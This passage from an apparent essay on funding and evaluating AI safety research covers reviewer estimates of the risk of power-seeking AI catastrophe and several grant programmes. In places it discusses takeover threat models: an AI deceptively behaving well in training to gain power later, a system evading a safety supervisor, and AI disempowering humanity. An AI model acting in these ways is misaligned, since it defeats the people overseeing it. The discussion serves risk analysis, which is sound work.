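Carlsmith rounded the overall probability to 5% and thought he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He also warned that the numbers were unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

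### Who reviewed it

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, two of which it added after the first ten. An academic economist also wrote one but declined to make it public. The reviewers' totals were:

| Reviewer | Background | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | Philosopher | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | Academic computer scientist | Below 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 0.4% |
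| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher on economic growth | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 2% |
| Anonymous | Software engineer on an AI research team | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI safety researcher and forecaster | 65% |
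| Nate Soares | Head of MIRI | Above 77% |

Carlsmith wrote that Open Philanthropy had solicited the reviews "from various sources", without explaining how it chose them. The instructions to reviewers don't mention a fee, and it isn't clear whether anyone received one. Carlsmith had already thanked two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, for comments on earlier stages of the report. He acknowledged a problem with his own views too, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, who were much more worried about it than most people.

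Naming reviewers let readers interpret their answers using what they already knew about them. Anyone who had followed MIRI, for example, would have expected a high estimate from Soares. For the two anonymous reviewers, readers had only a job description and no way to ask what they meant. This was a particular problem with the computer scientist, whose answer on timelines could mean either "more than 99%" or "more than 0.99%", and who may have misunderstood the last premise.

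Being named can also make reviewers more cautious, especially if they might want money from the funder one day. Open Philanthropy partly allowed for this on the form, where it told reviewers that it planned to show Carlsmith their answers but that they could email anything private to a member of staff. The instructions didn't mention publication, but Open Philanthropy got the reviewers' permission to publish. Some reviewers were still very blunt.

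### Where the disagreement came from

Kokotajlo and Thorstad disagreed by far more than most of the reviewers, but almost entirely about the middle of the argument:

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Kokotajlo's figure divided by Thorstad's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 75% | 1.03 |
| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 30% | 3 |
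| Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Product | 44% | 0.00002% | About 2 million |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo agreed about when people would be able to build the AI systems Carlsmith describes and about how bad it would be to lose power to them. If Thorstad had used Kokotajlo's figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment and kept his own figures for everything else, his overall risk estimate would have risen from 0.00002% to about 3%, close to Carlsmith's.

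Thorstad was sceptical that people would lose power permanently, and he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he later examined mathematical attempts to make such an argument, including a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and set out five challenges to such theorems. Kokotajlo thought that alignment would probably be hard, that clear warnings might never come, and that the world would respond badly even if they did.

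The other low totals came from smaller disagreements. Garfinkel answered 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75% on his copy of Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith's figure for each premise is less than three times Garfinkel's, but when the figures are multiplied together, Carlsmith's total is about 13 times Garfinkel's.

Garfinkel identified alignment difficulty as his most important disagreement. He asked how a training process that consistently penalised violence and coercion could produce a system that tried to conquer the world. He argued that the process would first have to produce systems that made clumsy attempts at conquest, which people would notice and correct. He thought it was an open question whether a dangerous AI would be like a plane crash, which engineers must work hard to prevent, or like a pair of exploding trousers, which no sensible way of making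 trousers would produce.

Carlsmith liked the comparison, but he worried less about people rewarding bad behaviour than about a system behaving well from a bad motive. A system that wanted power could behave well in training because it understood that this would help it get power later. It would then never need to make the clumsy attempts that Garfinkel expected people to catch. Carlsmith admitted that this was a specific story and said he would feel much better if he knew such deception would never happen.

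Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, reached nearly the same overall estimate as Garfinkel for different reasons. He accepted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty but lowered the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 20%. He pointed out that powerful companies and countries with bad aims already keep each other in check, and he expected AI systems to do the same. Carlsmith replied that humans compete with each other too, but this hasn't given chimpanzees any control over what happens to them.

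Aschenbrenner also gave only a 50% chance that humanity losing power would be a catastrophe. He thought people would stop a system with terrible aims, so one that took power would probably have fairly good aims, such as increasing economic output, properly understood. He suggested that an AI might even end up with better values than people have. Carlsmith disagreed on both points because he expected people in these scenarios to want to stop the system but be unable to.

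Research showing that alignment was difficult would have changed Garfinkel's mind much more than Aschenbrenner's, although their totals were similar (0.4% and 0.5%). A funder who saw only the totals might conclude that the two reviewers confirmed each other, so the separate probabilities are useful even to a reader who doesn't trust any of the totals.

### Objections to multiplying

Several reviewers thought the method itself made the risk look too small, a problem Yudkowsky had named the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discussed three versions of it in the report.

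People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 80% can't reach a combined probability above about 26% for six premises (0.8^6), however strong the evidence is. Adding more premises lowers that limit.

People also don't change their later answers enough when they assume the earlier premises are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, high-impact (trillion-dollar) failures have a 90% chance of happening, and if they happen, a 90% chance of leading to disempowerment. In a careful world, both chances are 10%. The probability of both happening is 41% (half of 81% plus half of 1%). A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance and multiplies will get 25%, because they overlooked that a high-impact failure is strong evidence of living in the careless world.

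Finally, the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his overall probability as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, given his probabilities for the premises.

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* called the 5% figure "much too low". Soares gave three probabilities instead of six, with 85% for timelines, 95% for the equivalent of alignment difficulty, and 95% for everything after that, which multiply to about 77%. He thought survival should be treated as the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it required three successes, each with a 60% chance given the ones before (an invented number), humanity would have only a 22% chance. Lifland similarly thought Carlsmith should have asked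 how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely, because avoiding one disaster leaves many other developers who could cause the next.

Readers of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also raised the problem. He agreed that it was a real concern, but he thought people should keep breaking claims into parts because a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. This is a good reason to keep the method, but it doesn't show that his own total was free of the bias.

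Carlsmith also pointed to an appendix in which he had rewritten the argument. One version has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gives about 5%. This is a weak independent check because he had tried to make the numbers consistent, and he didn't think it did much to remove bias. He also wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe, but each step in them is still another way for humanity to escape, so they don't answer Soares, who thought humanity would have to succeed at every step.

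The published figures give some support to the objection. Garfinkel later wrote that he was surprised by how small his 0.4% was, and that he would have predicted a couple of percent at the time. He had found it hard to separate high-impact failures from disempowerment and would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly. Kokotajlo's total of 65% was well above the 44% implied by his premises, though part of the difference could come from disasters the premises leave out. For many of the other reviewers, the total was the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, so comparing the two gives no evidence about bias.

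### What Carlsmith changed

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't give a reason. The reviewers' estimates are unlikely to have been the reason, since seven of the ten reviews in the first published set gave totals below 5%. He also raised the low end of his range from about 0.1% in the draft that reviewers discussed to about 1% in the later version.

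A second round of reviews let Carlsmith test the multiplication problem. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. They answered nearly the same survey, with a new question about whether their direct estimate of the overall probability differed from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

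Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reported the group's medians from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

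The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology but much more optimistic about what would happen next. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

Multiplying the forecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their median overall estimate. This looks like the bias that Soares described, but it could also come from combining different people's estimates, because the median of a group's overall estimates can differ from the product of its medians even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. The individual answers to the new question are better evidence, because they let us compare each person's direct estimate with that same person's product.

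Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. The written arguments hadn't moved him much, he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future. He thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill was less relevant. But he admitted that higher numbers would have made him more worried, so to be consistent he had to become at least a little less worried.

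Carlsmith later accepted another criticism, that the report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs an AI would face when deciding whether to seek power. He said he had tried to do better in a later report on scheming.

### What a funder could do with the reviews

Open Philanthropy could not get a reliable probability by combining the reviewers' answers. If the two totals given only as limits are counted as 0.001% and 77%, the twelve totals have a mean of about 17%, a median of 2.75% and a geometric mean of about 1%. None of these is obviously the right choice, especially since Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers at random. Two more reviewers who thought like Soares would have raised the mean a great deal.

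The differences between these estimates matter for grants. Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme would remove one hundredth of the risk. Its chance of preventing a catastrophe would be 1 in 2,000 if Carlsmith's original 5% is right, 1 in 25,000 if Garfinkel is right, and 1 in 500 million if Thorstad is right. A funder who puts an enormous value on humanity's future might pay for the programme in either of the first two cases, but even that funder would probably have better uses for the money in the third.

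If the funder gives all twelve reviewers equal weight, the mean is the right number for this calculation, and Kokotajlo and Soares contribute about 70% of it. Replacing Thorstad's estimate with zero makes no noticeable difference to the mean. For a funder who is unsure whom to believe, the gap between 0.4% and 0.00002% is therefore much less important than it looks. It would be more useful to find out whether the two most pessimistic reviewers deserve as much weight as the others.

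The funder could also use the reviews to choose what to investigate next. Aschenbrenner wanted technical work on whether many AI systems could deceive people in the same way for years, and on whether one system could improve too fast for anything else to keep up. He said the results could substantially change his estimate of 0.5%. These questions are a better guide to spending than the estimate because they identify research that could change a sceptic's opinion.

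But the reviews could not show whether any such research would make AI safer. Carlsmith had left out what people could do about the risk. Aschenbrenner wrote that it would be "extremely decision-relevant" to know how much of the risk anyone could prevent, and Carlsmith agreed that this was important but said it was outside the project. A high estimate of the risk also doesn't automatically favour alignment research, as MIRI's turn to policy shows.

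Aschenbrenner also called the report's subject "a (the?) central decision-relevant question" for Open Philanthropy, but neither Carlsmith nor Open Philanthropy connected a particular grant to the reviews when publishing them. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for years before Carlsmith wrote the report, so its later grants in the field aren't evidence that the reviews persuaded it. The only expense clearly connected to the reviews is the superforecaster project, which produced more reviews of the same argument.

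## Panels that compare proposals, from the Future of Life Institute to the UK Alignment Project

Carlsmith's reviewers estimated how dangerous AI might be, but Open Philanthropy couldn't use their estimates to decide which researchers to pay. Funders can make that decision through a competitive call, in which they announce a subject and a budget, researchers send in proposals, and reviewers choose among them. Open Philanthropy helped pay for two calls on AI safety, in 2015 and 2023, and the British government launched another in 2025 with a coalition of other funders.

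### The Future of Life Institute's call

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of this. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 applicants sought funding, and 37 projects won grants. Their subjects included teaching AI systems what people prefer, the economic effects of AI, and human control of autonomous weapons.

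AI experts read the first round of proposals, and a review panel met in late June to divide the money among the finalists. Open Philanthropy was considering adding to the budget, so FLI let it take part in the review. Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, joined the panel and helped Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications. The two concluded that $6 million would not pay for all the promising ones.

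At the June meeting, Open Philanthropy's representatives concentrated on the proposals that extra money would affect. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest. It had a better basis for choosing this amount than it had for MIRI a year later, because a funder with competing proposals and their budgets can see what another $100,000 would buy.

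Open Philanthropy's grant also solved an accounting problem, because it didn't have to be spent evenly. FLI had to spend Musk's money at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel chose a one-year project costing $100,000, three-year projects could use only $1.9 million in the first year, and because their budgets were generally the same every year, $100,000 would be left over in each of the next two. Lempel helped some applicants spread their budgets over three years.

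Some applicants weren't sure which research was eligible for FLI funding, or whether they should negotiate with their universities over a 15% limit on overheads. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed. It also thought the withdrawals might partly explain why few of the winning projects involved deep learning. This was a serious gap given how AI later developed, but the panel could only choose from the proposals that remained.

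Open Philanthropy also had to be careful about what FLI told it, because FLI was asking it for money. FLI had polled its reviewers and estimated how many first-round proposals were high-quality. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It could check the estimate only because FLI had shared the proposals.

### What Open Philanthropy knew after a year and a half

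Open Philanthropy published a follow-up when the projects had been running for a year and a half. It mostly avoided naming them, so as not to damage anyone's reputation, and described them in groups:

| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the call |
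| Policy and strategy | 6 | It probably wouldn't have funded them itself, and some might have happened anyway |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

These groups leave out eight of the 37 projects, or more if any of the groups overlap. Open Philanthropy also had low confidence in several of the judgments because it had not evaluated the projects in depth. Judging by its published accounts, it had spent far more effort on MIRI's five submissions than on all of these projects together.

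About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered its money, which probably made those grants possible. Open Philanthropy read their first-year reports and concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This was good news for Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't show whether the panel had ranked the proposals well, because there was no matching figure for the projects above the cut-off. If about three quarters of those had also gone fairly well, the ranking would not have predicted how well projects went in their first year.

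Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what difference Amodei had made. He had argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy believed they would not have advanced without him. Four of the ten won grants, which Open Philanthropy took as a sign that his presence had probably been useful. But Amodei was on the panel that made the final choice, so its decisions weren't an independent check on his judgment. The results of those four projects would have been a better test, and Open Philanthropy said it had no confident view of their likely impact.

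The most precise figures measured activity. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant recipients had "organized and/or participated in". The grants had paid for only 15 workshops, so other people probably organised most of the 87.

FLI's list of publications also shows why a count of papers, which weights them all equally, is a poor measure of relevance. One paper on the list, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is about training an AI system so that it doesn't learn to avoid being interrupted or switched off. Another, by Aijun Bai and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes a way for an AI to look further ahead when choosing its next action. That could make almost any planning system more capable, whether or not it was safe.

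After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried that researchers were describing their existing work as safety research to get grants. A panel may find this hard to detect, because someone who has worked on a subject for years can usually write a detailed and realistic plan for continuing. A researcher new to alignment will often have a vaguer plan.

The budgets were also small. Many projects lasted three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

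One of the winners was Benya Fallenstein's project at MIRI, chosen a year before Open Philanthropy's own review of MIRI reached a sceptical verdict. Amodei took part in both reviews, but how he voted on Fallenstein's proposal isn't public. The two verdicts are compatible, because a proposal can be among the best of 300 without leading to papers that impress a specialist. The Future of Life Institute credited this grant with the paper on logical induction, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI much more money in 2017. The institute also claimed that accounting for logical induction "can revolutionize" fields such as economics, a much stronger claim than any the 2016 reviewers had made about MIRI's work.

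### The National Science Foundation's criteria

Most US academics are more familiar with calls from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research. After the 2015 call, Russell encouraged NSF to include language like FLI's in one of its own. In February 2023, NSF went further and announced a programme on safety, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme.

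Researchers could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years for larger projects. NSF planned to award up to five of the smaller grants and four of the larger ones at each of two deadlines. At the maximum amounts, these grants would total $10 million per deadline.

NSF normally sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts, who judge its "intellectual merit" (its potential to advance knowledge) and its "broader impacts" (its potential to benefit society). These criteria correspond roughly to progress and relevance, but a proposal can have broader impacts without making any AI system safer, for example by training students or improving public understanding of science.

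For this programme, NSF therefore added four criteria about safety. A made-up proposal for a self-driving car shows how they would work:

- **Components.** The researchers explain which parts of the system learn from data and why they are appropriate. In the car, this might be the software that recognises pedestrians in camera images.
- **Rationale.** They state in plain language what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, such as never coming within a metre of a pedestrian, and why this matters.
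- **Safety plan.** They list the conditions in which the guarantee should hold, such as dry roads and speeds below 50 km/h, and describe a method for measuring how safe the car is.
- **Validation.** They explain how they will test the method, for example in a simulator and then on a small vehicle.

NSF returned proposals that lacked these sections without sending them to reviewers. It also excluded work that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. This exclusion addressed the problem of researchers relabelling their existing work, at least when that work was about performance. It could do less about a robotics laboratory that already worked on safety and would have continued without the grant.

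Open Philanthropy had much less influence than in 2015. It could observe the process and read proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews, but NSF ran the review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff couldn't take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. The outside experts advised an NSF programme officer, who considered their advice and made a recommendation to a more senior official.

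Every applicant received the full text of the reviews and an explanation of the decision, which they could use to improve a rejected idea or challenge a reviewer's reasoning in their next proposal. Other people could learn much less, because NSF treated the reviews as confidential. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had published nine reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016.

### Was it ordinary reliability work?

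NSF's first set of awards, announced at $10.9 million, went to 11 projects, about $1 million each. Researchers at Princeton proposed a supervisor that would watch a robot and intervene if it was about to do something unsafe. A team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, and another team worked on power systems. Only two project summaries, one from Harvard and a joint one from UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about AI that generates text or other sequences.

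Someone worried about AI systems seizing power could reasonably call most of this ordinary reliability work. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that make their own plans, which a car that misjudges a wet road doesn't do.

NSF's definition of safety was broader than this objection suggests. Its examples of failures included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the alignment problem well. NSF also mentioned examining a model's internal workings to find behaviour that tests had missed. Some methods for robots could also help with more advanced systems. The Princeton supervisor, for example, is meant to stop a dangerous action whatever caused it, though a system that understood the supervisor might find a way around it.

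The criteria still favoured problems in which safety is easy to define. A reviewer can check whether "stay a metre away from pedestrians" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise version of "don't gain power in ways people wouldn't approve of". The larger grants also required an experiment on a learning system, so a team studying an AI that didn't exist yet would have needed a convincing substitute to test. The reviewers could have followed their instructions and still chosen mostly projects on robots, vehicles and power systems. If that was the wrong mix, the call for proposals was more at fault than the panel's judgment.

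It is too early to judge the programme by its results, because projects from the first round could last three or four years and some will run until about 2027. NSF requires yearly reports, which it shares with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and a final public report, which it posts exactly as the researcher wrote it. Readers will therefore learn what each team thinks it achieved but won't get an independent assessment.

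NSF also set itself a more demanding test. It would consider the programme a success if developers of future systems could explain why those systems were safe in unpredictable conditions and support this with rigorous evidence. No single project can show this, and NSF states in its general principles that it may be better to assess broader impacts across many projects than one at a time. Open Philanthropy had taken much the same approach to FLI's grants.

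### The UK's agenda and advisers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Unlike NSF, AISI devoted the entire call to misaligned AI. In *Our priority research areas*, it asked how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

AISI divided its research agenda by academic discipline to attract people from fields such as economics and cognitive science who might never have worked on alignment. Some parts were much more detailed than others. AISI said this mostly reflected what it and its collaborators had worked on, and that applicants shouldn't read it as a ranking. It also welcomed projects that addressed its two questions in ways it hadn't listed. Still, an applicant who has to prove a proposal's relevance will find it easier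 where the agenda already describes the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute said that seven expert advisers would "guide the direction and research focus". They included the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio; Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research; and Marcelo Mattar, an expert on the human mind. Two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project's interest in provable guarantees of alignment. Like Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, the seven had views about what good safety research looks like, but they came from a wider range of fields.

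### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants first sent in a short expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for judging it:

| Criterion | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The project addresses a clear problem that fits the call's aims |
| Feasibility | The plan is realistic for the time and money available |
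| Innovation | The work goes beyond small improvements to existing research |
| Actionability | It will produce tangible results that others can use |
| Team and resources | These people can do the work, and the budget is reasonable |

An application had to pass all five. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which called them research sponsors, judged the expressions of interest and then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. An independent panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final panel because they might argue for the projects they had helped.

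This was a sensible rule, but AISI made most of the rejections before it applied. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Who judged | Applications | Went through | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | AISI's research sponsors | More than 800 | 101 | At least 87% |
| Full application | Independent panel, then selection board | 101 | 60 | 41% |

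The sponsors eliminated about 700 proposals and the panel about 40. AISI's researchers therefore had more influence on the final list than the panel did, and no one else would have reviewed a project that didn't appeal to them.

AISI also planned to review applications very quickly. They closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI intended to announce the shortlist a week later. The main statements in each application could run to 1,200 words, so 800 applications could contain nearly a million. The review may have taken longer than planned, since AISI announced the winners in February 2026, about three months after it had planned to notify them.

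Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. Those on the shortlist had their sponsor's advice, but those rejected in the first round couldn't tell whether AISI thought their idea was irrelevant, impractical or less interesting than others. This was a particular loss for newcomers to alignment, whom AISI had tried hard to attract. Writing 700 explanations would have taken a lot of time, but even a list of the criteria each proposal had failed would have helped.

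### The winners and their funders

The applicants came from 42 countries, and the winning projects came from eight. In one, economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what might happen if designers make a system forget things. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of system training will produce. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster. A reviewer judging the project's relevance would have to decide how much predictable training would help with alignment, and whether faster training might also help people build dangerous systems sooner.

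Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit developing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio founded LawZero and was also one of the seven advisers. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and its published procedure doesn't give the advisers a vote on individual grants. But it would have been useful for AISI to explain how it handled this case, since an adviser who guides a call's research focus can help a project without voting on it.

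The coalition included several AI companies. OpenAI joined in February 2026 and contributed £5.6 million of a total that had grown to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's statement that its money would not influence how AISI chose projects. That is plausible, because OpenAI joined after the applications had been submitted. But AISI's rules allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so companies in the coalition from the start, such as Anthropic, could in principle have had more influence.

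The late money probably allowed many more grants. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average, and at that rate the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 of them. As in 2015, a late funder could pay for projects that reviewers had already examined.

Some funders also supported particular projects. Brooks (2026) announced in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR would fund four Canadian projects at up to $165,000 a year each. If other members of the coalition had similar preferences, the 60 winners may not have been the 60 highest-ranked proposals on a single list.

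In February 2026, the government promised a second round for that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It now gave the first round's total as more than £27 million for more than 60 projects.

AISI checks on the winners more often than NSF does. It normally pays them monthly for work already done, and expects them to report on agreed milestones and talk to their sponsor. When a project ends, AISI's team compares the final report with the results the researchers promised. These checks should catch a project that does nothing, but a team can deliver everything it promised without contributing to safety. Projects generally last between six months and two years, so some will probably continue into 2028.

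### Comparing proposals and choosing the agenda

In 2016, nobody knew how often Open Philanthropy's reviewers would have been unimpressed by papers from organisations other than MIRI. A panel that reads many proposals gives a funder some idea of this. If one reviewer scores three proposals 4, 6 and 7 out of 10, and a more generous reviewer scores them 7, 9 and 10, they disagree about how good the proposals are but agree about which to fund first. The reviewers of MIRI's work had no rival projects to rank, so an unfavourable review could have reflected either a weak paper or a harsh reviewer.

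Comparing proposals doesn't remove biases that reviewers share. If both reviewers take three points off any proposal that uses unfamiliar mathematics, they will still agree, and the unfamiliar proposal will lose. MIRI would have had this problem in a competition too. Even a panel that ranked proposals perfectly would only identify the best of those submitted to it.

The chances of a proposal for more of MIRI's work on ideal reasoners would depend heavily on the call, even with the same mathematics. FLI's panel chose a project from MIRI in 2015. Under NSF's rules, the same researchers would have struggled even to get a review, because applicants had to describe a system that learns from data and a plan for testing its safety. AISI welcomed theoretical work, so they could have applied there if they explained how theirs would help with one of its two questions.

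Choosing the wrong agenda can also make many projects fail at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a call's approach to alignment has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each of 60 projects has an independent 20% chance of producing something useful, and if it isn't, none of them will. The funder would get six useful results on average, but would have about a 50% chance of getting none. A better panel might choose projects with a 30% chance instead, which would raise the average to nine without noticeably reducing the chance of getting none. To reduce that chance, the funder would have to improve the agenda or support projects that don't all depend on it.

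AISI did some of this by inviting applications from many disciplines and accepting ideas outside its list. It could also have asked sceptics to review the agenda before the call opened, then published their reviews, as Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's report. The advisers' public statements are endorsements, so they don't show which parts of the agenda the advisers doubted or what they would have added. A funder could also ask its panel to name the best proposals it rejected only because they didn't fit the call. If the same kind of proposal kept appearing, the funder would have good reason to change the agenda before the next round.

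## Decisions by the funder's own staff

AISI's researchers rejected about 700 proposals to the Alignment Project before an independent panel saw any. Some funders also leave the final choice to people inside the organisation, who consult outsiders when needed. The Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) have funded AI safety research this way, but some have explained their reasons publicly in far more detail than others.

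### Signed reasons at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, and a small group of fund managers decides how to spend them. Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, ran the fund's first two rounds. He gave mostly to established organisations and published little about his reasons. The managers who took over in 2018 made more and riskier grants and wrote much more about their reasoning.

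The managers could also act quickly. In early 2019 they had taken applications for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. They reopened applications for two weeks, then chose 21 grantees to receive a total of $875,150 through independent votes and discussion, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), which gives a payout date of 21 March. The managers noted in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) that the Centre for Effective Altruism still had to run its own checks on the grants.

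Open Philanthropy didn't name the members of the committee that set MIRI's later grants. At the fund, individual managers explained their choices. For the 13 grants in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the case for it. That manager can probably best explain what the grant might achieve, but is also the most likely to overrate it. For example, if five managers privately scored a grant 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, the average would be 5, but donors would usually read the case written by the manager who gave it an 8.

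Managers also don't always have time to write out their reasons. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a post on the November 2019 grants, Habryka gave only short explanations because the managers had been too busy, though he planned to write more later.

The fund also depended on a few people to judge technical work. After one manager left in early 2020, it looked for replacements with strong backgrounds in AI safety. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020) introduces Adam Gleave, a doctoral student working on technical AI safety at Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts. Both took part in a trial round before joining.

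### What happened to the grants

The fund did not commission the first broad check on these grants. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who was exploring with Nuño Sempere whether projects in effective altruism should get more evaluation. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He worked mostly alone and relied on brief searches of Google and two online forums. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23:

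| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summarised this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. His table shows a somewhat better result. Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected, and these received 41% of the money. The rate rises to 65% without the six grants he could find little about, and would be 74% if all six had gone well. That is quite possible, because some obscure projects he followed up on had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

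The six obscure grants were also larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000. If the five excluded grants are added, Sempere gave no verdict on 48% of the money.

Sempere's ratings measure success against expectations, but he doesn't specify whose. An ambitious project that falls short can rate lower than a modest one that does less good. The ratings also don't show whether a project made AI safer. One of the two he published in detail is for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, though his figures come to about 8. He rated the grant "more successful than expected", but he thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced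 researchers, donors or some wider change, which was hard to measure.

The other detailed example is a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated it "as successful as expected", relying largely on the organiser's account. Neither grant paid for research, so the published examples give little idea of how well the managers judged technical work.

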